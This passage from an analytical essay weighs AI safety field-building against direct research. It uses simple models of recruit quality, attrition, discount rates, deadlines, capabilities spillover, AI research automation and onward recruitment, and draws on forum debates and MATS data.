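AGB thought that something like 99% attrition could reverse the result. If recruits who don't follow count for nothing, recruiting is better when more than 5% follow. But the year of direct work would also have gone to P, so it is inconsistent to count work on P in only one case. If we count it in both, recruiting is better even if nobody follows, because two years of work on P are better than one.

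The share of recruits who follow therefore matters only if recruiting would have been worse than doing the research oneself without the change of cause. The table includes the multiplier of 0.16 from the cautious case.

| Years of work per year of recruiting | Share who must follow if the new cause is 10 times as good | Share who must follow if it is 3 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | None |
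| 0.5 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.16 | 58% | Even 100% is not enough |

In AGB's example, the recruits do all their work after the recruiter's change of mind, which also raises the value of recruiting. If they had done one of their two years of work before it, recruiting would be worth 4.25 years instead of 6.5.

Carey said the reply had changed his thinking a lot, and he edited his post to say that fixed views don't refute the haste consideration. But he concluded that recruiting is "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty". He expects little extra benefit from recruits changing their minds, since people who join because of the case for one cause rarely switch to another. He also thinks recruiting makes recruiters more fixed in their own ideas and takes up time they could have spent thinking.

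This second point could matter a great deal. In AGB's example, recruiting beats direct work by 5.5 years of work on P, but each year of delay in the recruiter's move to Q loses the equivalent of nine years of work on P. Recruiting would therefore lose its advantage if a year of it delayed the recruiter's change of mind by a little over seven months compared with a year of research. If none of the recruits followed the recruiter to Q, a delay of about six weeks would be enough.

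It is hard to say whether recruiting slows people down this much. A researcher finds out which ideas fail by trying them, while someone who runs an introductory course explains the same case to each new group. But recruiters hear many more objections. AGB's 25% is invented and Carey gives no figure for how many recruits change their views, so both sides rely on impressions.

AI safety researchers can also change their minds about which work is most useful without leaving the field. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. The commenter thought most of it comes from helping others understand AI and its risks, and that another large part could come from tools that help governments or companies coordinate. A recruiter who came to agree would want many recruits to stop doing research,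 but they might have good reasons to refuse, since their skills and jobs are in research.

MATS tries to stop its fellows from uncritically adopting their mentors' opinions. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) says the programme tells them to "download but don't defer". One month into the in-person phase, each fellow has to write a plan explaining which threat the research addresses and how it would help. Several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged. This is mildly encouraging, but switching projects is much easier during a fellowship than ten years into a career.

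### Recruits who make AI more capable

Capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, uses many of the same skills as technical safety research. A fellowship that teaches someone to run experiments on language models may therefore prepare them for either. One commenter on Bergal's post called this their "big concern" about field-building.

Another commenter replied that 1.4% of respondents to the 2024 MATS survey were working on capabilities. That is about three people in capabilities for every hundred employed in safety, not counting people who did alignment research independently.

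The 1.4% is one person out of 72. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who chose the capabilities category, but two of them replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities, and one of these also worked on alignment. The third described their work as "AI safety-boosting startups", which doesn't sound like capabilities work. One more reply in this category could double the percentage. Alumni who had left safety may also have been less willing to answer.

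In a later comment in the same discussion, Kidd gives a less favourable figure of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, based on MATS's long-term career data. If the alumni in safety jobs are roughly the 80% whom *Apply to MATS 9.0* counts in safety work, about 10% work on capabilities. That would be about 45 of MATS's 446 fellows, or roughly five per cohort. In 2023, Kidd thought even one to five per cohort was "very unlikely".

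Kidd is nevertheless less worried than he was. In 2023 he estimated that one more median MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly affect the risk, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left. He now thinks one new median safety researcher offsets about 100 new median capabilities researchers, although he says a ratio of one to ten "isn't crazy".

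On either of Kidd's estimates, a ratio of 8 safety recruits to 1 capabilities recruit is an excellent result. To cancel the benefit, each capabilities recruit would have to do as much harm as eight safety recruits do good, which is 80 times the harm in Kidd's less optimistic estimate and 800 times the harm in his preferred one.

However, Kidd's estimates are for the *median* researcher, and a programme that accepts a few per cent of its applicants may not produce median capabilities researchers. Someone on a pretraining team at a leading company probably advances AI much more than someone working on image generation. To see how much this matters, suppose that the organiser who brings in eight entrants a year finds that 80% of them do work the organiser values and 10% work on capabilities.

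| Harm done by one capabilities recruit, relative to the good done by one safety recruit | g | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (Kidd's preferred estimate) | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 (Kidd's less optimistic estimate) | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The organiser should go back to research when the harm reaches about five, well before the programme as a whole starts doing damage.

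In these figures, the organiser has the same share of responsibility for both kinds of recruit, which may be unfair. In 2023 the median MATS scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and Kidd argued that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. If so, MATS isn't responsible for most of the alumni who now work on capabilities. It may also have drawn some of the others away from capabilities work, which would be a double gain. The programme paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, partly to put off people who only wanted a career in AI.

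Some alumni are exceptions. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that without MATS they probably would not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% confident that this was a good thing.

Recruiters should apply the same standard to harm as to benefit. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it a "dangerous argument" that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon have done the same work. Someone who takes credit for getting a safety researcher into the field six months early should also count the harm of bringing a capabilities advance forward by six months. If research in the next few years matters most, losing six months of that time does serious harm.

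### Why the size of the two fields matters

One argument for Kidd's optimism is that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities. A commenter on Bergal's post illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. Even with this very pessimistic split, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, because the safety field grows by 50% and the capabilities field by only 5%.

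The argument works only if what matters is the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers. This is true in a simple model where dangerous AI arrives after 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, because the amount of safety work done by then depends only on that ratio. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, dangerous AI arrives in ten years, after 10,000 researcher-years of safety work. With the extra 500 on each side, it arrives in about nine and a half years, but after nearly 14,300 researcher-years of safety work.

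In this model the deadline comes nearly six months earlier, which matters unless extra people can make up for the lost time. A legislature may need two years to pass a law no matter how many people write proposals, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If safety depends mainly on such things, how soon dangerous AI arrives matters as well as the ratio.

The model also treats researchers within each group as interchangeable. If each of the 500 capabilities recruits counted for more than ten ordinary capabilities researchers, the ratio would get worse. With the 8 to 1 split that Kidd reports, each would have to count for more than 80. The size of the fields alone supports a break-even ratio of about one safety researcher to ten capabilities researchers, since adding them in that proportion leaves the 10 to 1 ratio between the fields unchanged. A break-even ratio of one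 to a hundred also requires Kidd's claim that the median capabilities researcher does little that matters, or a much larger gap between the fields than the commenter supposed.

Another commenter objected that some alignment research is really capabilities research. Methods that make today's models do what users want also make those models more useful, and the methods may not work on models much smarter than people. If this is right, some of the eight safety jobs in Kidd's ratio should count as capabilities jobs. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme form of the claim, but knew people who did.

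Recruiting too cautiously also has risks. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. Leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year. If capabilities work doubles while safety work doesn't grow, the ratio between them goes from 10:1 to 20:1, a far larger change than any fellowship could cause by sending a few people to the wrong employer. This doesn't justify careless recruiting, but a safety field that stays small to protect its quality could also fail.

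### Whether field-building helped create the AI companies

The most serious objection to field-building is that it may have helped create AI companies. A commenter on Bergal's post wrote that, "loosely construed", the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted from work to build the field of existential risk. The commenter argued that if we count them, field-building so far has probably been strongly net negative, but added that it isn't clear we should.

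AI safety has some definite links to the funding of AGI labs. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* notes that DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg pitched their biggest investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's research institute. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who also funds AI safety, put early money into DeepMind and later into Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, put $500 million into Anthropic.

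Most of these links are investments or grants, and only the conference looks much like field-building. They also don't show what would have happened otherwise. If other investors would have backed DeepMind a year later, the conference brought its work forward by a year, which may not have mattered much. But an average over ordinary recruits would miss this kind of harm. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 recruits do one unit of good each, one starts a company that does 1,000 units of harm, and the rest have no effect. The total is negative, even though a survey of alumni would show 80% of them doing good.

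abergal, which is Bergal's username, replied that she had heard versions of this argument and not found them very persuasive. If field-building gets the blame for speeding up the AI companies, she wrote, it should also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Her intuition is that the world would be worse off without that movement. She doubts that slower progress would have given society much more time to prepare usefully, because people would have been facing the same risks more blindly.

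She also argued that the danger is smaller now, because AI attracts so much money and interest for other reasons that one more recruit can hardly speed it up. This seems right for most recruits. In 2010 few people took the idea of human-level AI seriously, so a conference that brought some of them together with an investor could make a large difference. A student who attends a retreat today is very unlikely to have that effect. The exceptions would be unusually able people with new ideas about how to build AI, and recruiters especially want to find such people.

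Oliver Habryka, who leads the forum LessWrong, took a position between Bergal and the critic. He finds it "pretty plausible", but not obvious, that field-building has been net negative if we count the companies. Anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, and he thinks one benefit may be larger than the harm from speeding up AI. The benefit is that people who worried about AI early, for altruistic reasons, are on public record as having done so, and the world now draws on their ideas when deciding what to do about AI.

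Bergal, Habryka and the critic give no estimates, so whether the total effect so far is positive or negative is a matter of judgement. A recruiter doesn't need to settle this, because the next recruit could do a lot of good even if the total is negative, and a positive total would not make every new programme worthwhile. Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, or giving power to the wrong individuals. She recommends judging each programme separately.

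Habryka thinks some programmes are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. To tell them apart, he asks what incentives people will face in the places a programme sends them. He considers it a bad sign if they will mostly be rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and a good sign if their main incentive is to help other people understand what is happening, with some pressure to be accurate. He calls this the best short version of his test, and he expects some organisations to differ from others of their kind.

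One advantage of the test is that it doesn't rely on job titles. An alignment researcher at an AI company and one at an independent evaluator may do similar experiments, but the company also earns money when its models become more powerful. MATS alumni work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Kidd counts them all as working in safety. If four of every eight alumni in safety jobs worked at AI companies, moving those four to the other side of the ratio would change it from 8:1 to 4:5.

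Moving all four would be too harsh, since safety teams inside the companies can influence the most powerful models directly, and a company without them might be more dangerous. Habryka is also not a neutral judge, because he runs a forum for working out what is true about AI, and such a forum does very well on his test. But a recruiter can use the test without accepting all his conclusions, by asking where a recruit is likely to be working in five years and what that employer will reward.

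## How long it takes before a recruit's research counts

A recruit who wants to do the right work still contributes nothing until they are good enough to do it. In the formula for M, the factor L is the recruit's discounted years of work. It accounts for the time recruits need to become useful (the delay, D), the chance that they leave the field, and the possibility that a year of research is worth less the later it comes.

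### Discounts and deadlines

Suppose that research loses 20% of its value for each year it comes later, slightly more than the 18% in the cautious case. Suppose also that recruits leave at a steady rate h once they have started. Adding up the discounted years, and ignoring retirement, gives

L = 0.8^D / (r + h)

where r is 0.223, the continuous rate that matches a 20% loss each year. The last column of the table uses h = 0.11, which means that about one researcher in ten leaves each year.

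| Delay | Value of one year of research | L if nobody leaves | L if one in ten leaves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| One year | 0.80 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Three years | 0.51 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Five years | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.98 |

On the cautious inputs, the other factors for the organiser with eight entrants a year multiply to 0.96, so M is just under the figure in the last column. M is well above the break-even point if recruits need a year to become useful, and slightly below it if they need five.

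A discount rate makes the value of research fade gradually. Some people instead expect a deadline, after which more research makes no difference. By then, AI systems might do all the research, or governments and companies might have made the decisions that the research could have informed. If the deadline is T years away, a recruit with delay D contributes at most T − D years, and nothing if D is longer than T. The next table shows M for the same organiser, assuming that every year before the deadline counts equally and nobody leaves.

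| Time to the deadline | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Three years | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Five years | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Eight years | 7.2 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

If research is discounted at 20% a year, each extra year before a recruit becomes useful reduces the value of their research by a fifth. If there is instead a deadline in three years, a recruit who takes two years to become useful rather than one loses half their useful time, and one who takes three years contributes nothing. When the deadline is eight years away, going from one year to two removes only a seventh of that time. So a recruiter who expects a deadline soon should care a great deal about how quickly recruits become useful, and may have to turn down able people who need long training.

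The two models can give the same result. If the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year, research done three years from now has a 51% chance of being in time, and a 20% annual discount also values it at 51% of research done today. A 20% discount is therefore a sensible way to handle a deadline that could come in any year, but it works badly for someone with a particular date in mind. Someone who is fairly sure that nothing decisive will happen before 2028 should hardly discount research done in 2027, and should discount research done in 2031 much more heavily than 20% a year implies.

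### How soon recruits become useful

The delay depends on how early the recruiter reached the recruit. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, was given a book about AI risk in 2015 and began doing safety research on the side in 2022. At a discount of 20% a year, whoever gave him the book should count his career at about 21% of its undiscounted value, because the research began seven years later. MATS accepted him in early 2023, when he was nearly ready to start an organisation. The person who gave him the book may have had more influence than MATS on his decision to enter the field, but had to wait much longer for the result.

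Other people in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* moved faster. Max Nadeau, who now makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, had three weeks to learn the material before he taught at a machine-learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research. The teaching led to an internship there. Neel Nanda spent a year on three internships after his degree. He describes the first as "kind of useless impact wise", and says the second mainly taught him real skills and showed him that the career existed.

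Bergal chose people who had started safety-relevant work within the past five years and were already doing visibly useful things. The sample therefore excludes anyone who needs more than five years to get that far, which makes the delay look shorter than it is.

A commenter on her post asked whether short timelines (an expectation that very capable AI will arrive soon) were a reason to prefer direct work. The reply was that they count somewhat against programmes for high-school students, but that for everyone else the time between getting involved and doing useful work was "really short in many cases", under a year even for some university students. Someone else added that this was sometimes true of high-school students too. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal he feels that the field is somewhat better off each year because of capacity-building done that year or the year before.

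These impressions come from people who have watched many newcomers, and they make a delay of about a year plausible for the quicker recruits. An organiser needs the average for everyone who enters, which can't be worked out from these impressions because "many cases" could mean a third of recruits or most of them.

The recruiter's own preparations add to the delay. Suppose founding a fellowship takes nine months, admissions take three, the fellowship itself takes three, and fellows then need six months to find a job. The first recruits start work after 21 months. A recruiter who joins an existing fellowship skips the first nine months. With a deadline in three years, the new fellowship's first recruits would have 15 months to do useful work, while those from the existing one would have 24. Short timelines are therefore a fairly strong reason to join a programme instead of starting one, unless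 the new programme would reach people no existing one does.

### How long they stay

There is less evidence on how long people stay in AI safety. The best starting point is MATS's figure that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If all alumni entered the field, the average one finished two years ago, and the other 20% left at a steady rate, that rate is −ln(0.8)/2, or 0.11 a year, the value in the first table. At that rate, the average stay would be about nine years.

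This rough estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the missing 20% probably never entered the field, which would mean the others leave more slowly than the calculation suggests. But people who have left are also harder to trace, so the true rate could be faster. MATS could make a much better estimate from the long-term data on alumni careers that Ryan Kidd cites, which might show how many of each cohort were still in the field after one, two and three years.

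Hardly anyone has worked on AI safety for thirty years, so nobody can yet observe careers as long as the naive case assumes. How much career length matters depends on the discount rate. With no discounting, a leaving rate of 0.11 a year cuts a thirty-year career to an average of less than nine years and removes about 70% of the recruit's value. With a discount rate of 20% a year, it removes only about a third, because nearly 90% of the value of a full career comes from the first ten years. A recruiter with short timelines can therefore mostly ignore the risk that a recruit will burn out after the first ten years.

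Recruiters may also leave. In a 2014 discussion of when to do research, a commenter recommended doing some direct work while one still can, because people lose interest and movements disband. Someone who plans to recruit for three years and then return to research should allow for the chance that they won't.

### Whether early research is worth more

So far the 20% has been an assumption. The best-known discussion of whether early work deserves extra weight is Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which describes one effect that makes later work more valuable and four that make earlier work more valuable.

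The effect that favours waiting is *nearsightedness*. People can't see distant problems clearly, so a researcher who spends a decade on AI safety may learn that another risk was more important, that a different part of the problem mattered, or that ordinary AI research would have produced the same results. Later researchers also have better tools and, in AI safety, better things to study. Nobody in 2014 could run experiments on a language model that works on its own for a day, because no such model existed. These are reasons for a low discount rate, or even a negative one.

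*Course setting* favours acting early. If a field is moving in the wrong direction, it helps to find out before hundreds of people have built careers on the mistake. In a small field, a single good paper can reveal the mistake. But experienced researchers, rather than new recruits, usually set a field's course, so this reason for a high discount rate adds more to the value of the research the recruiter would give up than to the value of the recruits' first papers.

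*Serial depth* is another reason to start early, because some problems need a long series of steps that must be done in order. If a research programme has five such steps of six months each, it takes two and a half years however many people work on it. A recruit who arrives after two years can help only with the last step. Ord was least certain about this effect because his examples from business had timescales of a couple of years at most, which seemed short compared with the decades he had in mind. Somebody who expects a deadline in three years should take the effect more seriously than he did.

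The other two effects are *self-improvement*, such as education, and *growth*, which includes movement building. Both create resources that people can use later, when they know more about what is needed. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both were true, an hour of movement building would have been worth a hundred hours of research. He gave no data for either figure.

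Ord therefore advised putting more effort into growth and course setting in the decade after 2014, and leaving more of the specialist research for later. This advice depended on how far away human-level AI was. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building to gathering flexible resources and finally to specialist technical work.

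In the twelve years since Ord's essay, many forecasts of the decisive period have moved much closer. For someone who now expects it within a few years, Ord's reasoning mostly supports direct research, because the nearsightedness problem has shrunk and growth has little time left to produce results. In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum brought the essay back with a poll on whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the last decade. Mjreard, a commenter, thought it should have, because the community still has less talent and power than it needs to deal with its problems. That could well be right about 2016, but prioritizing growth could still be poor advice for 2027.

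Ord later added another reason for early research, crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each extra year of research will matter more. Research done now hedges against that case.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the field does 1,000 researcher-years of work this year and grows by 25% a year, and the danger is equally likely to arrive in three years or in ten. Suppose also that the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total done by the time the danger arrives. That total is about 3,800 if the danger comes early and 33,000 if it comes late, so an extra researcher-year is worth nearly nine times as much in the early case.

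A recruit who becomes useful in one year will do two years of research in the early case and nine in the late one. On average, that is worth 2.7 years of research done now. A recruit who becomes useful in four years will do no research in the early case and six years in the late one, which is worth only 0.6 years on average. The slower recruit misses the early case, where research is scarce, and contributes only in the late case, where there is already plenty.

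### Recruits who never catch up

AI systems that do research themselves are the most immediate reason to expect a deadline, and they prompted one of the sharpest disagreements under Bergal's post. One commenter guessed that "maybe 50%" of the people entering the field over the following year would always be worse at research than the best AI systems. The commenter, who forecast that AI would outperform top experts in 2028, called the line between these people and the other newcomers the "intelligence escape velocity". The commenter would therefore already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

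A second commenter disagreed, partly because they thought very little of the field's impact comes through research. They added that even in research, newcomers don't need five years of experience, because field-building attracts very able people who use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The first commenter accepted that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, but argued that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, even if they later have their impact some other way. The commenter also argued that newcomers may not need five years but will soon need some minimum understanding of AI safety, because otherwise an AI agent could do their job of managing other AI agents.

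The 50% is a guess, but later evidence makes it more plausible for some kinds of research. The evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

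A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continued, the horizon would be about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks, and more than a full working year in two years. Most students who start training today wouldn't improve fast enough to stay ahead on tasks like these.

Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a central part of AI safety research, and models still do it badly. But a recruit fresh from a fellowship might do it badly too, since METR's staff judged the designs by the standards of experienced researchers.

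OpenAI's figures are just as uneven. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Two months earlier, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) described systems that could do some well-defined tasks of a few days, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that this system could also do alignment research.

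On this evidence, the first commenter seems roughly right about recruits who would mainly run well-specified experiments, and too pessimistic about those with good judgement or a talent for policy. But good research judgement usually takes years of research to develop, and beginners have traditionally learned it by doing the well-specified work that agents are taking over.

Faster AI progress also shortens the time in which recruits can contribute. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

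Suppose a deadline was six years away at the old pace of AI progress, and the pace doubles, so the deadline is now three years away. If training still takes a year, a recruit's useful time falls from five years to two, which cuts their contribution by more than half. At three times the old pace, the recruit has one useful year, and at 1.3 times, about 3.6.

### Which way automation pushes the choice

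A recruiter gives up research this year, before most of this automation, and recruits add research later, when AI systems can do more of it. This timing lowers M, but two other effects raise it.

AI may make each recruit more productive before it replaces them. If a researcher who directs agents gets twice as much done each year, the gain outweighs a 20% discount, and a year of research that starts twelve months from now is worth 1.6 years done today. Recruits may not be able to afford the agents, however. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few recruits at a nonprofit will have a budget close to that. The gain also applies to everyone else in the field, so one more person adds less to the total than the doubling suggests.

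Automation also shortens the useful life of the recruiter's own research skills. Suppose a researcher spends this year on experiments that agents could do cheaply next year. The work only produces the results a year earlier, which at a 20% annual discount is worth a fifth of their full value. If the other inputs stay the same, giving up that year of research sacrifices a fifth as much value, and M is five times as high. Similarly, a researcher who expects agents to take over all their work in three years gives up only three years of useful research by leaving for good, even if their career might have lasted thirty.

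This helps a recruiter who can attract experienced researchers, policy specialists or good communicators, but not one who would bring in more people to run the same experiments, since AI agents could replace those recruits before they finish training. Someone whose own research depends on judgement that models still lack gives up much more by recruiting, especially this year.

Automation weakens the case for recruiting beginners into technical research, especially if the deadline is expected soon. With a deadline in three years, the organiser with eight entrants a year has an M of 1.9 if recruits need one year to become useful and 0.96 if they need two. A first-year student will often need two years or more. An experienced engineer or civil servant may need only a few months, and is also less likely to be doing work that an agent can do by the time they start.

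## What happens when recruits recruit others

The multiplier so far includes only the recruit's own research. But a recruit may also persuade a friend or teach a course, and the people who enter the field as a result may do the same. This can raise the multiplier a great deal if each recruit brings in at least about one more person, and if there are people left to reach and enough time for them to do useful work.

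### Adding up the chain

Let v be the average number of further people whom each recruit brings into the field. Someone who would have come anyway doesn't count towards v, and someone half as good as the recruit counts as half a person. One recruit leads to v people, those lead to v² more, and so on. If v is below one, the total is

1 + v + v² + v³ + … = 1 / (1 − v).

The total is 1.25 people per initial recruit at v = 0.2 and 2 at v = 0.5. If v is 1 or more, each generation is at least as large as the one before it, and the total keeps growing until the field runs out of people to recruit.

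Each generation of recruits also starts later than the one before, when research is worth less. Suppose the gap is three years and research loses value at the cautious case's continuous rate of 0.2 a year. Each person is then worth e^(−0.2 × 3), or about 0.55, times as much as someone in the previous generation, so we replace v in the formula with 0.55v.

| Further people per recruit (v) | Total per recruit, no discounting | Total per recruit at 0.2 a year |
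|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | No limit | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | No limit | 5.7 |
| 2 | No limit | No limit |

Without discounting, the total has no limit once v reaches 1, but at this discount rate v has to reach about 1.8.

To include onward recruitment in M, we multiply by the figure in the last column. At v = 0.5, this raises M from 2.6 to 3.5 for the organiser with eight entrants a year, and from 0.16 to 0.22 for the cautious version of Wage's recruiter. The organiser should still recruit and Wage's recruiter should still do research. At this v, onward recruitment changes the decision only for someone whose M would otherwise be between about 0.73 and 1. Wage's recruiter would break even if each recruit brought in about 1.5 others.

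A deadline can remove most of the benefit. Suppose research stops mattering in five years, recruits need a year to become useful, and they bring in others three years after they join. The first recruit does four years of useful research and each person they bring in does one, so at v = 0.5 the later recruits add half a year to the original four. If the deadline is four years away or less, the later recruits add nothing.

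These figures also leave out any research time that recruits give up to recruit others. If a recruit gives up a year of research to bring in half a person, that year has to be subtracted from the gain, just as the original recruiter's lost research was.

### Growth that levels off

Wage's argument for haste applies if recruits keep recruiting others indefinitely. If each person takes two years to recruit another like themselves, the number of such people doubles every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. Starting two years earlier therefore doubles the number of people at every later date.

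Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, argues that this greatly overstates the value of starting early, because growth eventually slows down. His example is a series of 23 periods:

1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, and then 50 in each of the remaining fifteen periods.

The numbers stand for wealth, but Tomasik applies the same reasoning to movements, so we can read them as people. Starting the movement one period earlier raises the total over 23 periods by only 5.5%, from 884 to 933, because it drops the 1 at the beginning and adds another 50 at the end. Anyone who saw only the first few periods, when the movement grows by about 100% per period, would think that a head start doubles the total.

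Tomasik is right that a head start does not double the total, but the 5.5% can make recruiting look worse than it is because it is the gain as a share of everything the movement will ever do. Somebody deciding how to spend the first period should compare the gain with one person's work in that period. The gain is 49 times as large, so in Tomasik's example the movement's first member should recruit.

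The advantage shrinks quickly as the movement grows. When the movement has 14 members and is about to gain ten more, one extra member brings growth forward by about a tenth of a period. With 36 people still to join, this adds about 3.6 periods of work. When it has 46 members and is about to gain the last four, one extra member adds only one period of work, because someone else would have filled that place in the next period.

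Tomasik also tests the haste argument against history. Suppose an activist movement in the 1970s was growing by 50% a year. If the value of early work rises in proportion to the movement's later growth, a year of one person's work in 1975 was worth 58 years of work in 1985 and almost 192,000 in 2005. Tomasik finds this very hard to believe of ordinary activists. He allows that a founder like Peter Singer, whose writing helped start the modern animal rights movement, might have had an effect that large, but he presumes the movement would have emerged without Singer, perhaps a little later or smaller.

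Even a curve that levels off may be too optimistic. Tomasik points out that most past social movements are now extinct, and that others shrank because they won or because people lost interest. If AI safety peaks and declines too, recruiting early may bring the peak forward without raising it much.

### When the deadline comes before saturation

Tomasik makes an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If the values of the first such systems become permanent, activism matters a great deal before they arrive and hardly at all afterwards. Starting a year earlier could then matter a lot if the movement is still growing steeply when they arrive, but it makes little difference if the movement has levelled off.

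The table uses his series to show the benefit of starting one period earlier if AGI arrives at the end of the fifth, eighth or last period. The last column applies if what matters is the size of the movement when AGI arrives, which is how Tomasik frames the exception.

| AGI arrives after | Total work, normal start | Total work, earlier start | Increase in total work | Increase in size on arrival |
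|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 28 | 51 | 82% | 71% |
| 8 periods | 134 | 183 | 37% | 9% |
| 23 periods | 884 | 933 | 5.5% | 0% |

Short timelines therefore restore much of Wage's case for haste, provided that recruits recruit others quickly. In Tomasik's series, the movement nearly doubles in each early period. A deadline in two and a half years leaves time for five periods if each lasts six months, but if each lasts three years, the deadline arrives before the first recruits have recruited anyone. People who expect AGI soon can't assume both that the field is still growing steeply and that each generation of recruits takes years to recruit the next.

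### What happened to growth in practice

The haste argument appeared when effective altruism was growing very fast. Zander Redwood, a commenter on Wage's post, warned that the movement would soon hit diminishing returns. He thought its members were already about the most enthusiastic people it would find, and that it would run out of other easy recruits in the next couple of years.

In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's post, Carey reports that effective altruism's growth fell from above 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% by 2018–2020. That decline lengthens the doubling time from less than two years to more than seven. Carey concludes that earlier outreach mostly makes a movement reach its full size sooner. He writes that nobody in effective altruism seems to believe the haste consideration any more, and that he had seen similar patterns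 in AI safety.

He was right that 50% growth would not last, but AI safety has since grown quickly again. More than three quarters of the technical safety organisations listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) were founded in 2021 or later. Anyone who saw slow growth in 2020 and concluded that the field had reached nearly everyone open to joining would have been badly wrong.

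The most likely explanation is that more people became open to AI safety. AI systems that many people could use themselves made the risks easier to take seriously, so someone who would have dismissed the subject in 2015 might have been open to it in 2023. A slowdown in recruitment can therefore mean that recruiters have run out of receptive people, or that they have to wait for events to persuade more. In the second case, a year of recruiting before those events may achieve much less than a year after them.

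### Whether early growth changes the final size

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, gives a general formula for cases like Tomasik's. If extra recruits only bring a movement's growth forward, then

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained.

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by one day. The benefit is the eventual size minus the current size, times the time gained. Here that is 90,000 days of work, or about 250 years, so each recruit is worth about 25 years. The same formula gives Tomasik's increase of 49, with an eventual size of 50, a current size of 1 and a gain of one period.

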